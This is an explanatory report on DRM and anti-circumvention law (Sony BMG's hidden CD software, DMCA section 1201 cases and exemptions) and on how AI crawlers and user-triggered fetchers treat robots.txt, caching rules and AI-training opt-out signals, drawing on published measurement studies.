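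### The bill for paying customers

Pirated copies usually come without DRM, so its inconvenience falls on the people who paid. The worst case on record is probably the hidden software on Sony BMG's music CDs.

On October 31, 2005, the software engineer Mark Russinovich reported that a tool he had co-written to detect hidden software had found some on one of his own machines, and that it came from a Sony BMG music CD. The label was using two protection systems from outside suppliers, XCP and MediaMax, and Halderman and Felten analysed both. XCP hid its files in a way that let any other program hide as well, and at least two malicious programs took advantage of this. MediaMax copied nearly twelve megabytes of files to the computer before showing the customer a licence agreement, and left software behind even if the customer declined. Both systems sent information about the customer's use to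 the supplier or the label.

The software was harder to remove than to install. No disc included an uninstaller. To get the first one for XCP, a customer had to fill out two online forms and wait days for an email after each. Sony BMG then made uninstallers for both systems easier to get, but each left behind a flaw that allowed a malicious web page to run any program on the computer. The company's first patch for a separate MediaMax flaw could trigger the attack it was meant to prevent.

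The customers took on these risks for very little protection. Halderman and Felten agreed with Biddle and colleagues that a label could not keep its music off file-sharing networks. The realistic aims were to slow copying between friends and control uses such as moving songs to an iPod.

They attributed the recklessness partly to differing incentives. The suppliers were start-ups with little reputation to lose, and each wanted its software on as many computers as possible to attract other labels. Sony BMG had a valuable brand at risk but probably knew too little about what it was buying.

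Estimates of the number of discs vary. Halderman and Felten, citing a class action complaint, give more than 4.7 million with XCP and over 20 million with MediaMax. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Lockyer Announces Settlement with SONY BMG* (2006) describes a complaint that gives a figure of more than 12.6 million with either system, but that figure covers only discs made between January and November 2005.

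Sony BMG paid California $750,000 in penalties and costs and agreed to refund residents up to $175 each for repairs. It also agreed to a $4.25 million settlement with 39 states, as Dan Kaplan reported in SC Magazine. A 2007 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required it to exchange the discs for unprotected ones, provide a working uninstaller for two years and get consent before installing such software again. By then the label had stopped releasing CDs that installed copy protection.

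Ordinary DRM does less damage but can still shut people out. A blind reader's software needs a book's text to read it aloud, and a lock meant to keep the text from copying programs may also keep it from that software. The law provides some exemptions, but sellers can also choose to withhold access. In 2009 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, complained that the read-aloud feature on Amazon's Kindle 2 competed with audiobooks, and Amazon then let publishers turn it off for individual titles.

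A customer who needs a server's permission also depends on the seller staying in business and choosing to keep the server running. In 2026, as its protection was failing, Denuvo began requiring players of some 2K Games titles to go online every 14 days for the games to start, according to Notebookcheck, a computer news site. When a seller shuts down its servers, customers can lose what they bought. Microsoft closed its e-book store in 2019, and customers' books stopped opening that July. It refunded the purchases and paid an extra $25 to customers who had written notes in their books, because they would lose those too.

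## What did laws against circumvention add?

Laws against circumvention gave copyright holders more people to sue. Copyright law already let a studio sue anyone who made unlawful copies of a film. The new laws also let it sue anyone who broke the lock or supplied the program that broke it, and some courts allowed this even if nobody had made an unlawful copy. The laws did not make the locks stronger, so they have worked mainly against companies with a known address and money to lose.

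### From the 1996 treaties to national law

In December 1996 a conference of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, adopted two treaties, one for authors and one for performers and record producers. Both require countries to provide "adequate legal protection" against people who get past the technical measures that rights holders use. This applies only to measures that restrict acts which the rights holder has not authorised and the law does not permit, so a country could arguably comply without protecting a lock that only stops lawful copying.

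The US Congress chose a broader rule in 1998, when it passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which added section 1201 to American copyright law. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Congress recognised that computers could deliver near-perfect copies quickly and on a vast scale, which would help pirates as much as sellers. It also hoped that legal protection would lead owners to offer more of their works in digital form.

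The first of Section 1201's three bans prohibits circumventing a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. To circumvent means to descramble or decrypt the work, or otherwise to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. Congress delayed this ban for two years, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* shows.

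The other two bans cover trafficking, which includes making, importing, selling or giving away a tool or service. One covers tools for getting past access controls, and the other covers tools for getting past copy controls. A tool is illegal if its maker designed it primarily to circumvent controls, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for circumvention.

| | Getting past the measure | Supplying a tool for it |
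|---|---|---|
| Access control | Illegal | Illegal |
| Copy control | Legal in itself, though the copying may infringe copyright | Illegal |

The table has a gap because some copying is lawful. The American doctrine of fair use lets people use parts of a work without permission for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research. Someone who gets past a copy control has already infringed copyright if the copy is unlawful, and has done nothing wrong if it is lawful. But few people can get past a copy control without a tool, and the law bans supplying one.

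A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each violation without proof of loss. A person who breaks the law wilfully and for financial gain risks up to five years in prison for a first offence. But Section 1201 generally does not require manufacturers to build products that respond to any particular protection measure, so the studios and broadcasters had to ask for separate rules on video markers and the broadcast flag.

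The European Union followed in 2001 with Article 6 of its copyright directive, which requires member states to ban circumvention by anyone who knows, or has reasonable grounds to know, that they are doing it, and to ban the trade in circumvention tools. Article 6 treats access controls and copy controls alike, so getting past a copy control is illegal in itself.

European law also handles exceptions differently. If rights holders make no voluntary arrangements for certain users, such as libraries or disabled people, member states must ensure that those users can still benefit from their exceptions. This duty does not cover works supplied online, on demand and under a contract, which is how most people now get films and music. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice added a proportionality requirement, in a dispute between Nintendo and a company whose devices let Nintendo consoles run other software.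 National courts must consider whether a less restrictive lock would have given comparable protection.

### A weak lock still counts

The first big test of section 1201 concerned the program that Johansen and his collaborators had written to unscramble DVDs. *2600*, an American magazine for hackers, posted the code on its website in November 1999, and eight film studios sued its publisher, Eric Corley, for trafficking.

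The defence argued that the scrambling did not "effectively" control access because its cipher was weak. Judge Kaplan rejected this in August 2000. Under the statute, a measure effectively controls access if, in the ordinary course of its operation, a person must apply some information or process with the copyright owner's authority to get at the work. A DVD player needs licensed keys, so the scrambling qualified. Kaplan pointed out that the defence's reading would protect only locks that nobody could break.

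He ordered *2600* to stop posting the code and to stop knowingly linking to sites that offered it. A federal appeals court upheld the order in November 2001. It accepted that computer code is a form of speech, but held that Congress could regulate what the code does. It also rejected the argument that the law left no room for fair use. The judges said that people could still copy parts of a film by pointing a camcorder at the screen, and that nobody has a right to copy by whichever method they prefer.

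None of this applied to Johansen, who lived in Norway. Prosecutors there charged him under an older criminal law, and two courts acquitted him in 2003.

The word "effectively" does exclude some locks. Lexmark, a printer maker, built an authentication step into its toner cartridges to block rivals' cartridges, and claimed the step controlled access to the software in its printers. In 2004 an appeals court disagreed, because anyone who bought the printer could read that software straight from its memory. The court compared the step to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock. A defendant could make the same argument about a website that sends the full article to every visitor and covers it with a subscription box.

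### The ElcomSoft trial

The ElcomSoft case tested the criminal penalties. The FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov in Las Vegas in July 2001, after he spoke at a hacker conference about the weaknesses of e-book protection. His employer, the Moscow company ElcomSoft, had been selling its e-book program over the internet. Prosecutors set aside the charges against Sklyarov in return for his testimony and tried the company.

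In December 2002 a California jury acquitted ElcomSoft on every count. The foreman said the jurors thought the product was illegal but did not believe the company had meant to break the law. The crime requires a wilful violation, which is hard to prove against a foreign company that sold its product openly. ElcomSoft had nevertheless stopped selling the program soon after Adobe complained, well before the trial.

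### Must circumvention lead to infringement?

Courts disagree on whether someone can violate the access ban without any link to copyright infringement. The first major ruling concerned garage door openers made by Chamberlain, whose software expected a changing code from the remote control. Skylink sold a universal remote that worked with them, and Chamberlain claimed that Skylink was trafficking in a tool for accessing Chamberlain's copyrighted software.

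In 2004 the Federal Circuit, a specialised appeals court, ruled for Skylink, which sold a universal garage door remote. Homeowners who use a remote to open their own garages are not infringing copyright, and the court held that section 1201 covers only access that bears a reasonable relationship to the protections copyright law provides. Otherwise, it reasoned, any manufacturer could put a little copyrighted software behind a simple lock and use the law to shut out competing accessories.

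The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, took the opposite view in 2010. MDY sold a program that played the online game *World of Warcraft* for customers. Blizzard, the game's publisher, used software to detect and disconnect such programs, and MDY altered its product to avoid detection. The court found that customers who used the program breached their contract with Blizzard but did not infringe its copyright. It still held MDY liable for trafficking because the text of the access ban does not require infringement.

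The liability covered only part of the game. Players already had the game's code, images and sounds on their own hard drives, and could open those files without passing the detection software. The software did guard the live game world, which players could experience only by connecting to Blizzard's servers.

The MDY case is much closer to the position of an AI agent than the DVD cases are. Like an AI agent, MDY's program acted for a customer with a valid account on a service that wanted to deal only with people. One important difference is that Blizzard required its customers to run detection software, and MDY deliberately hid its program from that software. A website that only asks programs to stay away has put up much less of a barrier.

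### Permission for three years at a time

Congress worried that the access ban would block lawful uses, so it created what one House committee called a "fail-safe" mechanism. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses of particular kinds of work, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office. Each exemption expires after three years unless someone asks to renew it.

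The first round, in 2000, produced two exemptions. There were six after the 2006 round, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, and in 2024 the Register recommended more than two dozen. The exemptions now let people repair cars, unlock phones, run security tests and make e-books work with screen readers, among other things.

Applicants have to prove that the ban itself, rather than something like a change in the market, is probably harming a lawful use or probably will within three years. Inconvenience is not enough. Even an exemption that everyone supports can lapse. In 2023 nobody filed to renew one that let disabled players use alternative controllers with video games, so the Register could not recommend it, although she favoured making it permanent.

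Charities, academics and law school clinics do most of the work of seeking exemptions. In *Unbalanced Interests*, Weinberg counts 96 organisations and individuals who took part in the round that ended in 2024 and together submitted more than 1,000 pages. Weinberg has himself petitioned for an exemption for 3D printers, and he wants Congress to reform or abolish the ban.

Exemptions are also inherently weak because they cover the act of circumvention but not the tools. At a 2009 hearing, the researcher Christopher Soghoian said that fewer than five film professors in the country could break DVD encryption unaided (U.S. Copyright Office, *Rulemaking Hearing Section 1201*, 2009). He said that people with an exemption downloaded a program from abroad, and that everyone at the hearings politely avoided the subject.

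In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption to get past protections on AI systems and study their trustworthiness, including problems such as bias that the existing exemption for security research might not cover. The Register recommended against it, and the Librarian followed her advice, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Register acknowledged that such research was important but attributed the researchers' difficulties to AI companies' control of their own platforms. An exemption would not change that control, since a company can close a researcher's account without relying on section 1201.

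The same round loosened the rules for text and data mining, the analysis of large collections of works by computer. Scholars at nonprofit universities may break the digital locks on e-books and films for this purpose, and the 2024 changes made it easier for them to share their collections with researchers elsewhere. Publishers have since objected to the use of this exemption for AI. The Copyright Office replied in an October 2026 notice that the exemption does permit circumvention to compile AI training data, according to Gayed (2026) in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*. An AI company could not rely on the exemption, because it covers only scholarly research and teaching.

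That notice belongs to the tenth round, whose exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office received 43 renewal petitions and intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which manufacturers opposed, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Eight weeks earlier, a federal appeals court had rejected an industry challenge to that exemption, as reported in Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software*. The repair exemption will now go through the full process alongside the proposals for new exemptions. Supporters have until December 7, 2026 to file their evidence, opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due a month after that.

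### Filming the television, and capturing the screen

The film industry did tell teachers to film a television instead of breaking DVD locks. Boing Boing described this, as did several people with a direct interest in the hearing of May 6, 2009. The digital-rights group EFF, which was seeking an exemption for remix video makers, wrote that the film studios' association had given remix artists the same advice. Public Knowledge described the association's sample recording as washed out, with a reddish tint.

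In 2001, the appeals court in the *2600* case had already suggested filming the screen with a camcorder, and a witness at the 2009 hearing recalled the studios' side proposing it several years earlier. It made legal sense because filming a screen does not decrypt or bypass anything. The studios could therefore tell the Copyright Office that fair use was still possible and that nobody needed an exemption.

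Opponents found this absurd. Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor who represented remix artists, said the suggested camera cost $900, not counting the tripod, the large television and the darkened room. She also argued that the studios had undermined their own case, because if a camcorder copy was good enough to watch, pirates would use one too, and the exemption could do no further harm. Jonathan Band, a lawyer for the libraries, asked why the studios bothered to encrypt DVDs.

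A lawyer from the Copyright Office then asked whether software could replace the camcorder. According to Tushnet's notes (2009), he played a clip made with a screen-capture program, and a film professor replied that its frame rate made it look like a silent film played at the wrong speed. The Office later asked in writing whether such programs were legal.

The libraries and their allies answered in July with the Library Copyright Alliance's *Screen Capture Questions* (2009). They understood that the software copies the picture from the computer's video memory after the player has decrypted it, and so does not circumvent anything. But they warned that the studios might disagree. In a lawsuit against RealNetworks, a software company whose product copied DVDs with the encryption still in place, the studios were arguing that DVD protection had several layers and that copying at any point inside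 the computer bypassed the remaining ones. On that theory, capturing the picture on its way to the screen would also be illegal. A judge blocked the RealNetworks product a month later, but her ruling was about copying from the disc and did not settle whether screen capture was legal.

The Copyright Office has also never fully settled whether screen capture counts as circumvention. In 2012 the Register decided that screen capture had become a satisfactory alternative to circumvention for uses that did not need high-quality images. In 2015 she concluded that users might not be able to tell whether a particular program circumvented anything, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2018) recounts. The film-clip exemption therefore covers screen capture in case it counts as circumvention. The software has to appear to be "offered to the public" as a way of copying films after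 the user has lawfully acquired and decrypted them.

That wording protects only the people and purposes the exemption lists, such as teachers and makers of noncommercial videos who use short clips for criticism. It does not protect someone whose AI agent takes screenshots of a streamed film or an e-book. That person may not need protection, because the libraries seem to have the better argument: the player has already decrypted the work with the owner's authority, and the agent copies what any viewer can see. In 2018 one witness told the Office that people trying to record Netflix had found the picture blanked to prevent capture. Disabling such a block would look much more like circumvention. In either case the screenshot is still a copy, and ordinary copyright law determines whether it is lawful.

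### Whom the law has stopped

Section 1201 has worked well against American companies that openly sold copying products. 321 Studios, a Missouri company that sold DVD-copying software, lost in two federal courts early in 2004 and closed that summer. RealNetworks settled in 2010, agreeing to stop selling its product and to pay the film studios $4.5 million.

Anti-circumvention law has worked less well against sellers abroad. The Antiguan company that had copied the repaired Blu-ray discs in 2007 stayed in business until 2016, two years after a court in Antigua convicted its owner. Within weeks of its closure, former developers had released the same product under a new name.

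The law has also deterred people who did not want to copy anything. The music industry's lawyer cited it in his 2001 letter to the researchers who had defeated the SDMI watermarks. In 2005 Halderman and Felten found problems with Sony BMG's hidden software before the public learned of it. They delayed disclosing the problems for several weeks while they consulted lawyers, and customers kept playing the discs during that time.

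Ordinary users have had little to fear from the ban on circumventing access controls. Weinberg found only 12 lawsuits with a real connection to it in one three-year period, and a single maker of design software had filed five of them. All 12 also included ordinary copyright claims, so he considers the ban arguably redundant. The count is not conclusive, though, because it leaves out the trafficking bans, on which the studios won their main victories. It also doesn't capture the companies that never launched a product because a lawyer advised against it.

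The film studios had limited expectations of the law. In 2009 their association conceded that programs for copying DVDs were widely available and widely used, according to Public Knowledge, but argued that copying would become normal behaviour if the Copyright Office allowed teachers to do it. On this view, the ban works by keeping copying slightly disreputable and the tools out of ordinary shops. The view has some merit, since no mainstream American media player came with a button for copying encrypted discs, but public disapproval does little to stop people who crack the encryption anonymously.

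AI companies mostly resemble RealNetworks more than they resemble the crackers, because they have offices, investors and products they want to keep selling. Content holders have begun to sue some of them under section 1201. A person who runs a freely downloadable AI model at home and keeps the results private is about as exposed to a lawsuit as someone who copied a DVD in 2009.

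## Do AI services obey sites that ask them not to read?

Anti-circumvention law protects technical measures, but many websites that object to AI reading have only published a request, which a federal judge has held does not count as one. The crawlers that OpenAI and Anthropic use to collect training data mostly honoured these requests when researchers tested them. Services comply less consistently when they fetch a page to answer somebody's question, which is how agents usually read.

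### How robots.txt works

The request usually takes the form of robots.txt, a plain text file at a fixed address on the site. The format dates from 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, formalised it in 2022 as RFC 9309. Three lines are enough to bar one crawler from almost everything:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
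```

The first line names GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. The second disallows the whole site, because the path of every page starts with a slash. The third makes an exception for the press kit. When two rules match the same page, the longer one applies, so GPTBot may collect only the press kit. A group of rules headed by an asterisk applies only to crawlers that the file doesn't name. If a site has no robots.txt file, crawlers may assume that it has no restrictions.

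Robots.txt relies on the crawler to request the file, find the rules that apply to it and follow them. The site's server does not check whether the crawler has done so before sending a page, so robots.txt alone cannot stop a crawler that ignores it. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* that RFC 9309 describes its rules as "not a form of access authorization".

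Robots.txt also controls only which pages a crawler collects, not what the crawler's owner does with them. *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reports that Gary Illyes of Google made this point in a video in October 2026. AI companies have partly worked around the problem by using different names for different jobs. A site can bar GPTBot but admit OAI-SearchBot, which collects pages for ChatGPT's search results. It can also use the name Google-Extended to restrict some uses of its content in Google's AI models without changing what Google's search crawler collects. But site owners have to know all these names and keep up with new ones.

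### Signals about use

Several newer signals let a site object to a particular use of its content rather than to a named crawler. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, devised Content-Signal, a robots.txt line that states separate preferences for search, AI answers and AI training. Cloudflare has said that it adds the line to the files it manages for customers. Mehri and colleagues found it on 26 of the 569 startup websites they checked in October 2026, but they did not test whether any AI company acts on it.

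The IETF has been working on a common standard for nearly two years. Its working group's charter, on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, covers a shared vocabulary for preferences about AI and ways of attaching those preferences to content. IETF notes describe the group as "back to square one" by late 2025, after it failed to agree on a draft. Its members were still arguing over what terms such as "AI Output" and "Search" should mean. In March 2026 its chairs proposed a pared-back version, and IETF notes from that period repeat that the group is not building any means of enforcement. The August draft, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), warns that its contents do not reflect consensus. The group's draft on attaching preferences to web pages had already expired.

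On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a simpler proposal by Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic. A site would write an ordinary robots.txt group but replace the crawler's name with a shared label, `__usage_ai-training`. With that label, the example above would opt the whole site except the press kit out of AI training at all four companies. According to *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026), a group that uses an asterisk to address every crawler does not count, so a site that already bars all crawlers still has to add the new label to express this preference.

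Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet put their shared AI training opt-out signal into effect when they announced it. Microsoft will start on February 1, 2027 and Google plans to follow early that year, while OpenAI and Anthropic have given no date, according to Rijo (2026), *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. On March 1, Microsoft will stop treating its older opt-out markers as AI preferences, so sites that rely on them will lose their opt-out unless they switch to the new signal. The proposal has no formal standing as a standard, according to the IETF's page for Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, and OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary.

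The shared label also does little to restrict agents, because it concerns training. Google is a partial exception, since it will also avoid using opted-out sites as sources for Gemini's answers. The label does not apply when an agent from one of the other companies opens a page for its user.

Licence files are meant to go further by stating terms. Really Simple Licensing, a format launched in 2025 and backed by publishers including Reddit and Yahoo, lets a site list machine-readable conditions and prices. Another proposal, *terms.txt* (2026), would cover consent and payment for agents. It describes robots.txt as a preference signal used as a licensing system, and dismisses several later files, including ai.txt and llms.txt, as declarations "with nothing behind them". Any licence file that a reader can ignore without penalty has the same problem.

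A regulator can give an opt-out signal legal force. In June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority imposed a binding requirement on Google, which then began testing a switch that lets site owners opt out of AI features in its search results, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*. Google cannot simply drop that control, as Microsoft is doing with its old markers, but the requirement covers only Google.

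### The European reservation

European copyright law gives some opt-outs legal force. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining. Article 4(3) removes that permission if the rights holder has expressly reserved the right, and for material online the reservation should be machine-readable. A company that mines the work anyway infringes copyright unless another permission or exception covers it. A valid reservation therefore deters companies that a European court can reach, even though the file containing it doesn't block access. Reservations do not bind research organisations, which have their own exception with no opt-out.

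The directive does not specify a format. Its preamble lists a website's terms and conditions as an example of machine-readable means, although these are usually ordinary prose. Publishers have responded with at least ten competing technical mechanisms, according to *AI preferences and opt-out signals* by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. IPTC recommends thirteen techniques and notes that the signals on a site sometimes conflict.

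It is also unclear whether the site owner or the hosting service chose some of these signals. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) separates opt-outs that website owners wrote from those that came with their hosting service. The e-commerce platforms Shoptet and IdoSell and the German host PixelX insert an opt-out by default, whereas Squarespace and Cloudflare leave the owner to turn it on. An AI company could argue that a default the owner never noticed is not an express reservation. The owner could answer that they chose the host and left its settings in place.

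The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose AI models in Europe to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. A code of practice, published in 2025 to help them comply, commits its signatories to following robots.txt when they crawl for training data. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety chapter, which does not contain that commitment.

All of this is clearest for training. The directive defines mining broadly enough that a single fetch made to answer a question might also count, but it does not mention such fetches.

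### Which sites object

News publishers object most to AI crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared thousands of news sites that a rating organisation judged reputable with several hundred it judged unreliable. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. The reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, and the misinformation sites named fewer than one. In archived copies, the share of reputable sites barring AI crawlers grew from 23 percent in September 2023 to nearly 60 percent in May 2025.

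An AI company that obeys robots.txt therefore loses access to many of the better sources and very few of the worst. Popularity may explain part of the gap, because reputable sites in the sample tended to be more popular and may have had more staff to maintain robots.txt files.

Companies that want customers to find them rarely ask AI services not to read their sites. Of the 569 startup sites in Mehri and colleagues' sample, 467 named no AI crawler in their robots.txt files. Eighteen barred a training crawler, and five barred a program that fetches pages at a user's request. Mehri and colleagues run a business that measures how visible companies are in AI answers, but they published their method and data, and anyone can check a site's robots.txt file.

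### How crawlers behaved in 2025

The most careful test of whether crawlers obey robots.txt comes from Duke University. For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) changed the file on one of the university's busy websites every two weeks. They began with the normal version, then asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, then restricted most of them to one section of the site, and finally barred most of them altogether. They exempted eight search-related crawlers from the two strictest versions.

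Average compliance across types of bot fell from 62 percent for the 30-second wait to 31 percent for the single section and 26 percent for the full ban. Kim and colleagues concluded that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. Part of that fall may have a duller explanation, since a bot that visits only now and then will satisfy a 30-second wait without ever having read the rule. The averages also hide a large difference between bots:

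| Bot | Operator | 30-second wait | One section only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 40% | 0% | 3% |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's bots followed the full ban perfectly, and the average was low mainly because of other visitors. Browsers running without a screen, which scrapers commonly use, complied with the full ban about 1 percent of the time. Apple had promised to respect robots.txt, but Perplexity and ByteDance had not.

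These figures cover only bots that give their names, and names are easy to fake, so some violations that Kim and colleagues recorded may have come from impostors. Scrapers that pass themselves off as ordinary visitors don't appear in the table, so it probably overstates compliance. A new rule can also take time to have any effect. Among AI assistants and AI search crawlers that had read a robots.txt file, fewer than 40 percent consistently checked it again within a week.

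### Pages fetched for a user

In autumn 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, studied what happens when AI services fetch pages to answer questions (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026). They set up two websites, asked AI services about pages on them and logged every request to their servers. Each page contained codes that nobody could guess, so a service that quoted the right code must have obtained that page. The researchers also put a different tag in the web address they gave each service, so they could tell which service a request came from even if the visitor did not give its name.

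They tested the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google. They also tested the consumer apps of ten services, where a researcher entered the questions by hand. They ran most conditions at least three times, starting the runs between September 15 and November 10, 2026. Google's tool often failed on the test sites, so the firmest results are for the other three companies.

Only Anthropic's fetcher requested robots.txt. It had fetched the file within the hour before 99.9 percent of its page requests, and it kept its copy for about an hour. The researchers saw no request for the file from ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's fetcher, and none they could trace to xAI. Of the ten consumer apps, one requested the file before its first page and five did not. Two apps never fetched a page, and the evidence for Claude and Meta AI was unclear.

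From this, Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt. But the file on both sites allowed every crawler to read everything, so no service had a rule to break. The conclusion rests on whether each service requested the file and on what the companies have published. The two agree for OpenAI, whose documentation states that for ChatGPT-User "robots.txt rules may not apply". xAI's documentation doesn't address the question. Its fetcher also identifies itself as an ordinary browser, and a request for robots.txt cannot carry the researchers' tag, so xAI might have read the file without the researchers noticing. A company could also consult a copy that another of its crawlers had collected. A stronger test would bar the fetchers and check whether they still read the pages.

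The Duke results suggest that OpenAI's practice has changed. In early 2025 Kim and colleagues listed ChatGPT-User among the bots whose operators promised to respect robots.txt, and during the full ban it requested only that file. By late 2026 it was not requesting the file.

The KAUST researchers also tested Retry-After, an instruction that an overloaded server sends to tell visitors to wait before trying again. With the wait set to ten seconds, none of the fetchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI waited and then tried again. OpenAI's retried too early after one type of error and gave up after another. Anthropic's made no second attempt. xAI's typically sent about six overlapping requests for each question, whether or not the page was working. Anthropic's approach doesn't harm the server, but its user may miss a page that was down only briefly.

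### Is a fetch for a user crawling?

OpenAI reasons that a person starts each of these visits, and that robots.txt is for automatic crawling. Web browsers don't check robots.txt either, and nobody expects them to. Software that reads pages aloud to blind people also converts those pages into another form on the user's behalf. If someone is free to open an article, it seems odd for a file written for search engines to stop them from asking a program to open and summarize it.

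Chen and colleagues reply that a browser shows the page to the user, whereas an AI service hands it to other software, so robots.txt arguably applies to the fetch. RFC 9309 does not settle the matter, because it defines crawlers as automated clients and does not mention fetches that a user triggers.

Two further facts count against OpenAI's position. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that between 40 and 50 percent of reputable news sites barred OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, by name, so OpenAI can't say those owners had only training crawlers in mind. Some services also keep the pages they fetch and use them to answer other people's questions, which a personal browser doesn't do. OpenAI's argument is strongest for a page that the service fetches once, uses for one person and discards.

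Anthropic also applies robots.txt to its user-triggered fetcher, which shows that a company can offer the feature and still respect the file. Under this policy, Claude may refuse to fetch an article that the user could open in another tab.

### One fetch, four hundred answers

To test whether services reuse pages, Chen and colleagues asked about a page from one account, then asked a different question about it from another. If the second answer contained the right code and no new request had reached the server, the service must have kept the page. The programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI shared pages between customers in every completed trial. Of the eight consumer apps tested, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat always shared pages between users, Grok did so in two runs out of three, and Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI did not.

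The shared copies go out of date. After the researchers changed a page, OpenAI began giving updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic and xAI could repeat the old version for a day or more. Even when OpenAI's fetcher had just collected the new version, about 60 percent of OpenAI's answers still came from the old one. On eight public data feeds whose values only increase, the typical answer was about an hour behind from OpenAI, eight hours from xAI and eleven from Anthropic. Google's answers were nearly always current.

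Websites can already send an instruction called Cache-Control with a page, stating how long others may reuse a copy or forbidding them to store one. The researchers tried 19 settings, and OpenAI and xAI ignored all of them. Anthropic also ignored them until mid-October, when it began fetching pages marked "no-store" afresh for each question, at least on the test sites. On a public feed with the same marking, it often answered from a copy more than ten days old.

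An AI service pays a publisher less if it reuses its copy of an article. If a publisher charges one cent per fetch and 400 people ask the same service about one of its articles over 24 hours, the publisher might expect $4. But if the service keeps its copy for a day, it fetches the article once and pays one cent, or 0.0025 cents per answer. If it keeps each copy for 30 minutes and the questions arrive at a steady rate, it fetches the article about 45 times and pays 45 cents. The publisher's log records only the fetches, so it doesn't show that 400 people asked.

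The publisher could raise the price to make up for this, but it would have to guess how often each service reuses a page. A price that suits a service answering 400 questions from one copy would be far too high for one that fetches the page every time. Fetches can also outnumber readers. xAI usually makes six requests for a single question, which would cost it six cents if the publisher charged for each.

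These figures are hypothetical, and Chen and colleagues could not measure how often reuse happens in practice, because that depends on how many people ask about the same page. They also tested only two new websites, and AI services may treat established publishers differently. Reuse does have one advantage for publishers, which is that their servers handle fewer requests.

### What existing rules could fix

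Chen and colleagues think that Cache-Control is still the right way for publishers to limit how long others reuse their pages. AI companies could start following it without any new standard, as Anthropic's partial change in October shows. If a service followed "no-store" in the example, it would fetch the article 400 times and pay the full $4. But the publisher's server would handle all 400 requests, and many publishers would rather be paid for each use without the extra traffic.

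Some gaps need new mechanisms. An AI service may fetch several pages while exploring a question and use only one of them, but an overloaded server has no way to identify the request that matters. Chen and colleagues suggest a short label that marks each request as essential or exploratory. Cache-Control applies to whole pages, whereas an AI service may store passages from several sites and combine them in one answer. It is still unclear how the rules should apply to such passages.

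Cache-Control limits how long a copy may be used but not how many answers may be based on it, so a publisher that wants payment for each answer has to rely on the AI company to count them.

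## Can a site recognise AI agents and turn them away?

A site can usually recognise an agent that gives its real name. It has much more trouble recognising one that works in its user's own browser, because the visit looks like the user's. A site that needs more than a request in robots.txt can have its server check each visitor before sending the page. The server can look at the visitor's name, network address and behaviour, set a test, or ask for a signature, a payment or a login. Many sites leave most of this to a content delivery network, a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai whose machines stand between a site and its visitors.

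### Names and addresses

Every request for a web page includes a line of text naming the software that sent it. OpenAI's on-demand fetcher uses the name ChatGPT-User, and a server can refuse any request with that name. Anyone can copy a name, so AI companies also publish the network addresses their fetchers use. A site can check a request against these addresses, which are hard for an impostor to use.

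In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) tested how sites respond to these names. In October 2026 they requested pages from 4,705 of the world's most popular sites, changing only the name between requests. The table shows the share of sites that refused each name but served the same request under Chrome's name.

| Name on the request | Sites refusing it |
|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% |
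| An invented research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User (Anthropic, on demand) | 17.7% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI, on demand) | 21.2% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI, training) | 26.2% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic, training) | 27.8% |

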